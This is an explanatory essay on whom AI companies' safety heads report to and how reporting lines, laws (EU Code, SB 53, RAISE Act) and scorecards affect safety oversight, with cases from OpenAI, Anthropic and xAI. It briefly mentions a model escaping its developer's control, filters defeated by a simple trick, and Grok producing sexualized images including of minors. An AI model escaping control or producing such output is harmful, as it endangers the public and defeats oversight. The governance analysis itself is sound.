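# Who AI safety leaders report to, and what the reporting line changes

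## What a reporting line is and which safety posts it concerns

Companies that build advanced AI models employ people whose main job is to keep those models from causing harm. A reporting line connects such a person to the superior who directs and assesses their work and can remove them from the post. Depending on the company, the safety head (the most senior person whose main job is the safety of the company's models) may report to the chief executive, the research chief who runs model development, an executive in product, legal affairs or policy, or the board of directors. The choice matters because safety work sometimes produces reasons to delay a launch or to spend money on something other than a more capable model, and some superiors have more to lose than others from acting on those reasons.

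### What a superior controls

A superior has power over a safety team through ordinary management, such as assigning tasks and deadlines, approving new hires and moving staff to other projects. The team also depends on the superior for much of its information, because the superior attends the meetings where executives discuss launch dates and can grant or refuse access to a model still in training. The superior's power over pay, promotion and removal influences staff even when it isn't used. An employee has a reason to soften her objections to a launch if she knows that its sponsor will write her annual assessment.

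Internal auditors examine a company's operations on behalf of its board. Their rulebook, the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), lists threats to their independence, including managers who restrict access to data or personnel, press auditors to change their findings, or cut the audit budget until the auditors can no longer do their job. In one example, the head of audit reports to the chief financial officer and must audit the treasury, which the same officer runs. A team that tests models for a research chief whose own staff built them is in much the same position.

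### Solid, dotted, functional and administrative lines

Dunmore, an invented company, has 150 employees and a chatbot built on its own model. Four executives report to its chief executive: the research chief and the heads of product, legal affairs and infrastructure. Six people test Dunmore's models for dangerous abilities, and their leader reports to the research chief, who decides her pay and can dismiss her. This relationship is called a solid line. She also has a dotted line, which is a second and weaker duty to report, to a committee of the board. She presents her results to the committee every quarter, and it can question her but has no say over her pay or her job.

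The team's placement is the division it sits in and the number of managers between its leader and the chief executive. This team is in research, with one manager in between. If Dunmore put a vice-president between the leader and the research chief, the team would still be in research, but each objection would have to pass through one more person who could settle it or drop it.

Organizations can also split a superior's powers into functional and administrative reporting. Suppose the board committee starts to approve the testing team's mandate and budget, and the research chief can no longer appoint or dismiss the team's leader without the committee's consent. The leader now reports functionally to the board, but still reports administratively to the research chief, who approves her leave and runs the weekly meeting. The *IIA Model Internal Audit Charter for the Public Sector* (2024) divides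 the powers over auditors in the same way. Their functional superior is the governing body, while the organization's head deals with administrative matters such as "day-to-day operations".

However, the word "functional" can cover different powers. Under the IIA's general standards, the board authorizes the appointment and removal of the head of audit but only gives management input on pay. Under the public-sector charter, the governing body gives only input on appointment and removal as well, because some public bodies lack the authority to hire. It is therefore safer to check who exercises these powers than to rely on the label. The IIA's *Chief Audit Executive's Guide to Domain III* (2024) likewise says that a charter establishes the line to the board, and that the board demonstrates it by taking an active part in appointing, evaluating and removing the head of audit.

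### Five kinds of safety post

The word "safety" covers at least five jobs. Alignment researchers study how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Dangerous-capability testers measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems. Product-safeguards engineers build the filters and monitoring around the product customers use. Trust and safety staff enforce the company's rules against people who abuse that product. Security staff protect the company's systems, especially the model weights, which are the files of numbers that make up a trained model.

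At Dunmore, the alignment researchers and the testers report to the research chief, the safeguards engineers to the head of product, trust and safety to the head of legal affairs, and security to the head of infrastructure. Safety work therefore reports to four different people, and the chief executive is the first person with authority over all five teams. If the testers and the safeguards engineers disagree about whether a filter is good enough, they must settle it themselves or take it to the chief executive.

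Companies also split and rename these posts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, replaced its trust and safety division with three teams after the division's head stepped down in 2023, according to a short news item, *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Superalignment on aligning future systems more intelligent than people, and Preparedness on assessing the safety of new models. Security was separate too. The Information, a technology news outlet, wrote of the company's "safety and security teams" when chief executive Sam Altman gave up direct oversight of them in March 2026.

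Job titles in the press are a poor guide to which safety post someone holds. *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, is about the leader of one team, which worked on transparency within safety systems. Seven weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) called Johannes Heidecke "head of safety" and, further down, head of safety systems. Anyone who compares two companies' safety heads should first check that they do the same job.

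### The three lines model

Risk managers in banks and many other companies usually sort such posts by their role in handling risk, using the three lines model, which the IIA maintains. People in the first line make and deliver the product and manage its risks. The second line supplies expertise, monitors the first line and challenges it. Internal audit, the third line, examines the work of the other two and answers to the board, independently of management. The IIA stresses that the lines are roles, not departments, so one team or even one person may hold first-line and second-line roles at the same time.

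Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied the model to AI companies. Schuett argued that the first line in a research lab runs from the senior researchers who lead individual projects to the executive responsible for research or product development. The second line consists mainly of risk managers and of legal and compliance staff. Lawyers who only advise belong to the second line, but those responsible for ensuring that the company complies belong to the first. The third line is internal audit, which medium-sized labs usually lacked when Schuett wrote.

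Safety teams fit this scheme badly. Schuett thought that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could take on second-line work, but he observed that they rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management and, on balance, advised companies against giving them the role. That advice is now dated, because a year later OpenAI had a Preparedness team doing second-line work. Its task, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*, was to evaluate models for "catastrophic risks" before the public could use them. The IIA's definitions, applied to each post's tasks, give roughly the following division.

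| Post | First-line work | Second-line work | Main line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Training a model to behave as intended | Reviewing another team's model for signs of deception | First |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Running tests for developers during training | Judging whether the results permit a release, and challenging those who want one | Second |
| Product safeguards | Building and operating filters | Checking other teams' filters against company rules | First |
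| Trust and safety | Closing abusive accounts | Writing usage rules and monitoring how product teams apply them | First |
| Security | Operating the systems that guard model weights | Setting security standards and testing whether others meet them | Second |

The last row is the most debatable. The IIA names information and technology security among the objectives of second-line roles, yet many security engineers mainly run systems. None of the five posts belongs to the third line, because the people who hold them all take part in management decisions. If Dunmore's internal auditors hired outside experts to repeat the testers' work and report to the board, those experts would be doing third-line work.

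The model is relevant to reporting lines because a second-line post is weaker when its holder reports to the head of the first line. Among the criticisms that Schuett collected, Arndorfer and Minto, writing about financial institutions, found that second-line staff are often too close to the people who seek profit and can adopt their attitude to risk. Zhivitskaya warned that the second line may not notice that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Reporting to someone else can reduce these problems, and the IIA accepts that a chief risk officer may report directly to the board. But it also holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines.

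Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in which 75% of those familiar with the model said their organization followed it, but found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The model is useful for describing who does what in an AI company, but a company's adoption of it is weak evidence that the company is safe.

### Agenda-setting, escalation and budget protection

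A reporting line can change three things about safety work. The first is agenda-setting, which means deciding which risks the safety staff study and which tasks come first. At Dunmore, the research chief can tell the testers to drop a six-month study of deception and spend the time on tests required for the next launch. This can happen without any hostility to safety, because a superior with a launch in March will tend to find the tests for that launch more urgent.

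Escalation means passing a concern upward to someone with the authority to act on it. The strength of an escalation route depends on how many people can stop the concern and whether the person at the end can delay a release or only pass on advice. Dunmore's testers have a short route to the research chief, who can order more training or hold back a model. That route is much weaker if their concern is about the research chief's own decision.

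Budget protection consists of rules that stop a superior from moving safety staff, money or computing power to other work at will. Safety researchers run their experiments on the same scarce chips that the company uses to train its models and run them for customers, so a team can keep all its staff and still lose the computing power it needs.

A reporting line can help a safety team in some of these ways and hinder it in others. A team inside research may learn of a new model early enough to choose its tasks well, but the person who allocates its computing power also has the most other uses for it. A team that reports to the board may have a secure budget and be able to raise concerns directly with the board, but hear about the model late.

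### How an outsider can establish a reporting line

Few outsiders see a company's organization chart, so most have to infer the reporting line from other sources. Official documents can show which committee or executive formally decides on a release, but they usually omit who sets a safety leader's pay or can dismiss her. (The line is easier to find for internal auditors, because the IIA requires their charter to record the reporting relationships.) A job advert sometimes names the manager the new employee will report to. This shows what the company intended when it was hiring, and becomes misleading if the company later moves the post or never fills it.

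Leaked memos are more direct. In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, which drew on reporting by Wired. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* places the interim head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, under Glaese, and aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* places Glaese under Chen, so at least two managers stood between Jain and the chief executive. A memo like this shows who the superior was on a given date and gives the leadership's reasons, but usually not the rules on budget or removal. Insiders can reveal changes that a company never announced, but often only one person is the source, as with the 2024 report that OpenAI had reassigned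 the head of Preparedness, Aleksander Madry. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported the next change at the top of that team, based partly on Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's LinkedIn profile, which now read "Former Head of Preparedness". A spokesperson then explained that OpenAI had consolidated safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that reviews evidence on severe risks and advises the leadership.

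The press also publishes organization charts, but the best known are largely behind a paywall. The Information updated its OpenAI chart on July 16, 2026. It covers "more than 30 people" out of roughly 4,500 employees, and non-subscribers see only the eight directors and a few facts about the company. Its Anthropic chart, updated on May 18, 2026, covers 64 people at the developer of the Claude models, which then had around 3,000 employees. The free part lists seven directors and five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors and has no financial stake in Anthropic. Neither free part shows who any safety leader reports to. A recently updated chart can also contain old information. The July chart describes co-founder Greg Brockman as spending most of his time writing code, in the same words that Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy (2026), in *OpenAI*, used in March,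 whereas Axios in August described him as building a leadership team and meeting more customers than ever. For Anthropic, Pasricha (2025), in *Anthropic*, also covered 64 people, when the company had about a third fewer employees.

Free substitutes can be wrong. *Anthropic PBC*, a page from the diagram software company Creately, shows Anthropic's research, product, engineering and policy leaders reporting directly to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. By Amodei's own account, reported in Fore's *Dario Amodei has only 1 direct report, his chief of staff* (2026), only his chief of staff reports to him, and every other senior leader reports to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. A wrong job title can mislead just as badly. SiliconSnark's *Sam Altman Delegated AI Safety to Go Build Datacenters* (2026) put OpenAI's safety teams under Mark Chen, whom it called "Chief Risk Officer". Chen is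 the chief research officer and runs the first line, whereas a chief risk officer would head the second.

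## What laws, codes and published scorecards require

The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York leave companies free to decide whom their safety head reports to. They require companies to manage severe risks and to document how they do it, and California also requires a channel for anonymous reports. The most detailed rules on who should be responsible for safety are in a European code that companies may choose to follow. Outside researchers also score companies' safety documents, although a low score has no legal consequences. (OpenAI has in addition made agreements with state attorneys general that bind no other company.)

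### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of very large-scale harm, but it does not assign this work to any particular post. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply. Companies that sign it commit to its measures, and those that don't must show by other means that they comply with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and recall them were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

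The Code's Safety and Security chapter divides responsibility for risk into four parts. Oversight means supervising the company's whole process for assessing and reducing risk. Ownership means managing the risks themselves and responding to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping the owners and watching how well the process works. Assurance means checking that the process is adequate and informing the board. A company must assign all four but can distribute them among directors, executives, operational teams and auditors to suit its structure.

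The chapter also describes one arrangement in more detail, and a company that adopts it is presumed to have met the requirement. A board committee or another independent body has oversight. The executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, own that risk. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, is in charge of support and monitoring, and must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business that may create the risk. A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar role, gives assurance to the board. Smaller companies can use lighter versions, such as giving oversight to a single director.

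This is very close to the three lines model, with a board committee above the lines. Under the Code, a research chief is suited to owning risk but not to monitoring it. Alignment researchers mostly do first-line work, so they can report to the research chief without difficulty. Dangerous-capability testers are a harder case because they also judge whether a model is fit for release. If they work in research, someone outside research needs enough knowledge and authority to challenge their conclusions.

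The Code requires fairly limited independence. The requirement covers the monitoring executive's own duties but not her superior's, so she may still report to a chief executive who is eager to launch. No measure specifies who sets her pay or who can dismiss her. The chapter comes closest in its list of signs of a healthy risk culture, which includes incentives and enough independence for staff to assess risks without bias.

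The Code requires a company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to everyone with responsibility for systemic risk, and the amounts must be appropriate to the risks. But it sets no minimum, and it leaves companies to decide whether an executive can move chips from safety experiments to a training run halfway through the year.

### California's SB 53

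The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is binding law and took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a frontier safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The law doesn't specify those practices, so a company doesn't have to name a responsible officer, create a board committee or keep its testers apart from its developers.

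A company's own framework can fill this gap, because the law also requires the company to follow the framework it publishes. If a company commits in its framework to having the safety head report to a board committee and then ignores that commitment, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company can change the commitment, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework.

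This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A framework that commits only to "appropriate oversight by senior leaders" is very hard to violate, but the attorney general can check whether a company follows a reporting line that its framework sets out. A regulator or journalist who wants to use SB 53 to determine a reporting line should first look at how specific the framework is.

The provisions on reporting concerns are much more exact. They protect "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. A large frontier developer must give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company if they believe in good faith that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken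 the law. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

The company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. Safety staff therefore have a legal route to the board that does not depend on their superior's cooperation, but it is slow, and the law does not require the directors to act on what they receive.

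SB 53 also forbids retaliation against a covered employee who has reasonable cause for such a concern and reports it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the authority to investigate. An employee who sues over her dismissal, for example, has to show that her report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the law's major success is widening the range of safety issues that employees can report to the authorities, but notes that only a select group can use the internal channel. A product manager who hears that test results have been altered may fall outside that group, although California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of legal violations.

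### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law will take effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not yet bind companies in early December 2026, but the state had begun to prepare. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the Department of Financial Services had opened registration for large developers and that the attorney general had announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17.

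The first version of New York's frontier AI act came closer to regulating reporting lines than the final one does. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original required companies to designate senior compliance personnel, hire an independent auditor every year and refrain from retaliating against employees who reported safety concerns. Lawmakers removed all three requirements, so summaries of the act from 2025 are likely to misstate its governance rules.

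The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now contains the same governance item as California's law, word for word. But New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while California requires them only to describe how they "approach" it. That difference might support a demand for more information about who is in charge. A company must also give the state three contacts to answer official inquiries, but they need not have any authority over safety. The act creates no anonymous channel. A company that violates the act, including by failing to follow its own framework, faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

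These rules could still change. According to Cooley, the Department of Financial Services has broad power to write more rules, which may include extra reporting or publication requirements, and in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. Illinois has its own law, SB 315, which starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

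### How SaferAI scores risk governance

Both state laws make companies publish frameworks but specify little about governance, so outsiders need another standard for judging those frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study done at the organization SaferAI, scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Risk governance makes up a quarter of the total score. Within that quarter, decision-making counts for 25%, while advice and challenge, audit, and oversight count for 20% each. Culture counts for 10% and transparency for 5%.

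A company scores 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention, 25% on one it covers partially and 75% or more on one it covers in detail. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm commitments. No criterion covers who the safety head reports to, but several cover posts and bodies that affect a reporting line. For example, full marks for an executive risk officer require an executive who ensures that risk management runs properly, has enough staff to do it and does not own the risks. The table shows seven companies' scores on four of these criteria, and its first row gives each criterion's weight in the governance score.

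| | Governance score | Executive risk officer | Committee advising management | Internal audit | Board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Weight* | *100%* | *3.3%* | *3.3%* | *10%* | *10%* |
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
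| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The two best-known safety frameworks have almost opposite strengths in SaferAI's ratings. Anthropic scored well for its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive responsible for carrying out its framework, and OpenAI for its Safety Advisory Group and its board's Safety and Security Committee. Neither company scored above 25% for internal audit. The median governance score for all twelve companies was 20%, but a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 75%, so most of what SaferAI looks for in governance already exists at one company or another.

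Anthropic's 75% for the RSO is probably generous. The officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belonged to the first or the second line. If the RSO makes the decisions that a risk officer ought to challenge, the post fails the criterion's test of independence. Cohere's 25% is stranger still, because the company received it partly for having its chief executive delegate authority over risk to the chief scientist, a post that at many AI companies includes running model development.

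Some scores should be treated with further caution. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came second on governance. Google DeepMind lost points on advice and challenge after it replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", though the councils may well have continued working as before.

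The method's main limitation, as that last case shows, is that it measures what companies promise in one document. A company with strong internal controls will score badly if its framework is short. A company can also score well and break its promises. As an example of a broken commitment, Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. I would read a low score as a list of questions to put to the company, rather than as proof that nobody there can challenge a launch.

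### The AI Safety Index and an earlier survey

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index based on a wider range of evidence, including safety research and the documents that accompany new models. The July 2025 edition had 33 indicators in six domains. Its governance domain mainly covered each company's legal structure and mandate, and its whistleblowing policy. The institute looked at whether the whistleblowing policy was public, how good it was and how the company had treated people who spoke up. Only OpenAI had published its full policy.

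These indicators help in judging escalation but provide little information about agenda-setting or budgets. The ranking also depends on the choice of evidence. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind overall, at 21% to 20%, whereas Google DeepMind scored higher on the Safety Index. The researchers attribute the difference to their own focus on explicit commitments.

Many of the practices behind these codes and scorecards appeared in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023). The survey asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices and received 51 responses. About 98% of respondents agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and allow outside audits. The 50 practices also included having a chief risk officer, a board risk committee, and an internal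 audit team that reports to the board and is independent of senior management.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since it took place before most companies had published a framework. SaferAI's later criteria include many of the practices that the survey's respondents supported, and Markus Anderljung, one of the survey's co-authors, was a vice-chair of a working group for the later EU chapter. Agreement between the three is therefore weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached the same view. The agreement is also about what experts think companies should do, and isn't evidence that these structures prevent harm.

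### One arrangement under each rule

Suppose that Dunmore, the invented company, has grown to 2,000 employees and annual revenues of $900 million, and now trains models above the 10^26 threshold. The leader of its testing team is now the safety head. She no longer has a dotted line to the board and reports only to the research chief, who decides what the directors hear about model risks. No other executive monitors those risks, and Dunmore has no board risk committee or internal auditors.

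| Standard | Where Dunmore passes | Where it fails | What the standard leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (voluntary) | The research chief owns the risk | Oversight, independent monitoring and assurance | The safety head's pay and removal |
| SB 53 (binding) | The reporting line is lawful if Dunmore's framework doesn't promise another | Nothing, provided that an anonymous channel exists | The safety head's superior, seniority and resources |
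| RAISE Act (binding from 2027) | As in California | Nothing | As in California, and anonymous reporting |
| SaferAI's criteria | Release rules and outside audits can still score well | Executive risk officer, board committee, internal audit | The safety head's superior |
| Safety Index, July 2025 | A good whistleblowing policy can still score well | Nothing that follows from the reporting line alone | The safety head's superior |
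| 2023 expert survey | Testing and risk assessment before release | Chief risk officer, board risk committee, internal audit | The safety head's superior |

Dunmore could fix its position under the EU Code without changing who its safety head reports to. It could make its head of legal affairs responsible for monitoring, set up a board committee and hire an internal auditor. Whether this would improve safety depends on how much the new monitor can find out. A lawyer with no technical staff would have to rely on summaries from the research division, so the Code's requirement that monitors have adequate staff and information matters as much as the separation.

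California's law would help the safety head in some disputes but not others. Suppose she finds, a week before a launch, that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and the research chief insists that the filters are good enough. The law protects her from retaliation if she objects to the research chief or goes to the attorney general. She can also use the anonymous channel, but the directors might not see her report until the next quarter, long after the launch. If her complaint is that the research chief has taken half of her computing power, she probably can't use the channel unless Dunmore's framework promised her that computing power. Breaking the framework is itself a violation.

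The arrangement would barely lower Dunmore's SaferAI score. If Dunmore received no points for an executive risk officer, a board committee or reporting on risk to senior management and the board, it would lose 16.7 of the 100 points for governance. Governance is a quarter of the total, so that is about four points out of 100 overall. It would lose another 2.5 for having no internal audit. A company could score high overall even if its safety head can't reach the board, so an investor or regulator who wants to know whether she can would need to check the individual criteria.

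## Placing safety under the chief executive

In most AI companies, the chief executive is the lowest-ranking person who can overrule both the head of research and the head of product. A safety head who reports to the chief executive can therefore get a decision on a launch without first persuading either of them.

Suppose Dunmore moves its safety head out of the research division and has her report directly to the chief executive. Three weeks before a launch, her testers find that a simple trick defeats the new model's filters. Under the old arrangement, the research chief could have settled the matter before the chief executive heard of it. Now she raises it at the weekly executive meeting, where the heads of research and product are her equals and the chief executive can postpone the launch immediately. Engineers are also likely to respond faster when her staff request access to a half-trained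 model, because the request comes from an executive's team.

The arrangement depends on how much time the chief executive has for safety. If Dunmore's chief executive can spare only an hour a week for the safety head, she will spend it on the next launch. She can then set most of her own agenda, but perhaps nobody above her will notice if a long study of deception loses its chips to a training run. The chief executive also answers to the board and investors for growth, and delaying a launch may cost revenue he has promised them. If he rejects her advice, only the board can overrule him, and he still decides her pay.

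### OpenAI's transfer of March 2026

Sam Altman directly oversaw OpenAI's safety and security teams until March 24, 2026, when he told staff that he had given up the role. The Information reported that he wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale". The safety teams moved to the research organization under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security moved to the scaling organization under Greg Brockman, the president. Brockman reported to Altman, according to the chart that Palazzolo and colleagues updated two days later, so security was still only one step from the chief executive.

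Altman also told staff that day that OpenAI had finished the initial development of its next major model, codenamed Spud, and would close Sora, a video app that employees had called a drag on the company's computing resources. Walt Disney then abandoned a planned $1 billion investment linked to Sora. The safety teams changed superiors as a new model was moving toward release, when their findings were most likely to affect a launch date.

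The reported reasons are about Altman's time and don't explain why safety staff would be better off under Chen. The choice had some logic, though, because Chen already had some responsibility for safety. Exactly a year before the transfer, in OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), Altman had given him and two other executives larger roles. Chen's was to keep pushing "the frontier in capability and safety", as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update*.

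The 2025 announcement also shows how quickly a chief executive's priorities can change. OpenAI said then that Altman was "focusing more on guiding the ChatGPT maker's research and product efforts", according to *OpenAI Expands Leadership Team as Altman Refocuses on Tech*. A year later he was concentrating on money and data centers. That may have been sensible, since a company can't train or run its models without enough chips. But the safety and security teams stopped reporting directly to him for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

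Critics objected mainly to the teams' new position. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* complained that OpenAI had made safety subordinate to research instead of giving it an independent oversight role. The satirical SiliconSnark suggested that a chief executive who cared about safety might attend one safety meeting a quarter. Neither is a strong source, and Intelligibberish also cited critics who had confused Chen's post with a chief risk officer's. Its main objection still holds, because the head of the first line now supervised the people who judge whether the first line's models are safe.

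Security's position changed again within ten days. Fidji Simo, a senior executive, went on leave, and Brockman took over the product organization in her absence, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). This change, which required no decision about security, made the security teams' superior also responsible for products whose launch those teams might want to delay.

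In July, OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. The Financial Times then reported that the company had also disbanded its Preparedness team that month. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed.

The March transfer does not explain all of this. Heidecke's departure followed a long series of safety exits and team closures (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*), and OpenAI had reassigned its head of Preparedness as early as 2024. Still, the arrangement Altman chose in March lasted less than four months.

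### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has written its main safety post into a public policy. The company promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in the first version of its framework, in 2023, and has kept the commitment in later versions, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on December 2. The RSO alone makes some decisions under the policy, while others require the chief executive or the board.

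| Decision | Who makes it under version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| How to interpret and apply the policy | RSO |
| Whether a major contract is consistent with the policy | RSO reviews it |
| Whether a risk assessment is adequate, and what it means for developing or releasing models | Chief executive and RSO |
| The same decision, when the case depends heavily on how little Anthropic adds to risks that other developers already create | Chief executive and RSO, with explicit approval from the board and the LTBT |
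| Changes to the policy | Chief executive and RSO propose them, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT |

The third row describes the most important power. Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report on the company's models and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the RSO then make "the ultimate determination" about the report and any plans that depend on it. The board and the LTBT receive the decision afterward, except in the case described in the fourth row.

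The policy has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the RSO. Read literally, it requires both to approve, which would give the RSO a veto. The RSO's listed duties support this reading, because they include approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model. But a veto is much weaker if the chief executive can replace the RSO, and the policy doesn't cover how an RSO is appointed or removed.

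The judgment of the chief executive and the RSO matters more than it used to. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy set out the protections that each level of capability required and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now considers a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to ask whether there is a strong argument that a model is safe. In most cases, the chief executive and the RSO decide whether that argument is strong enough.

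Both known holders of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) post are co-founders with demanding technical jobs. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over as RSO in 2024 from Sam McCandlish, who was then chief technology officer. Anthropic was then also recruiting for a more junior post on responsible scaling, perhaps because neither founder could do the daily work. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't name the RSO, so it's unclear from that version whether Kaplan still holds the post.

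It also doesn't say who the RSO reports to. If the RSO reports to the president, Daniela Amodei, as the company's other senior leaders do, Anthropic doesn't strictly place safety under the chief executive. The RSO would share decisions with the chief executive but depend on the president for performance reviews and pay. This could make it easier to disagree with the chief executive, though perhaps only slightly, because the president is his sister and chairs the board.

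A founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes a special share that the seven co-founders will control together and that will carry 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will separately elect a majority of the directors. A co-founder who serves as Responsible Scaling Officer therefore helps control the company, and can oppose a launch without fearing for her career as an outside hire might.

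The same position gives a founder reasons to favor growth, and holding two jobs leaves less time for each. A chief science officer who is responsible for research would also not fit the EU Code's model arrangement for monitoring risk. The joint decision in version 3.4 suggests that the RSO is a first-line post, which SaferAI's researchers had left open. If so, Anthropic would need someone else to challenge the approval.

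It is also unclear whether anyone outside Anthropic could enforce its commitment to have a Responsible Scaling Officer. The company calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. A regulator would have to check whether those documents contain the same commitment.

### xAI after its safety leaders left

As of early December 2026, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has no identifiable separate head of safety. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, led its research and safety teams until he announced his departure on February 10. The next day, chief executive Elon Musk told staff that xAI would have four core groups (Oreskovic, 2026, *Musk reorgs xAI after X-odus*). They covered the Grok chatbot and voice technology, video, coding, and software agents, and none was for safety. Norman Mu, who had led a safety team working on model training,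 and Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, left around the same time.

xAI also lost leaders outside safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* that half the founding team had gone, and that the general counsel and chief financial officer had left within the past year. Musk said the reorganization would "improve speed of execution".

Musk also rejected the idea of a safety team. According to the blogger Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, he responded to the departures by saying that such teams are powerless and exist to reassure outsiders, and that safety is everyone's job. He has a point about teams that can't affect a decision. But if safety is no one's main job, no one is responsible for arguing for caution when disputes between the four groups go to Musk.

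Former xAI employees say that Elon Musk, its chief executive, sided against safety. One told The Verge that "safety is a dead org at xAI", according to TechCrunch's *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?*, and another accused Musk of trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he associated safety with censorship. By then, users had created more than a million sexualized images with Grok, including some of real women and minors. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reported similar complaints from the same interviews. Both sources were anonymous, and at least one had left xAI before the February departures, so their accounts may be out of date.

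In a lawsuit, former xAI engineer Devin Kim alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety while developing Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he claims that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present on safety to its leadership. If he is right, a safety concern can fail to reach even a chief executive who is closely involved in the product.

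### When a chief executive's attention helps

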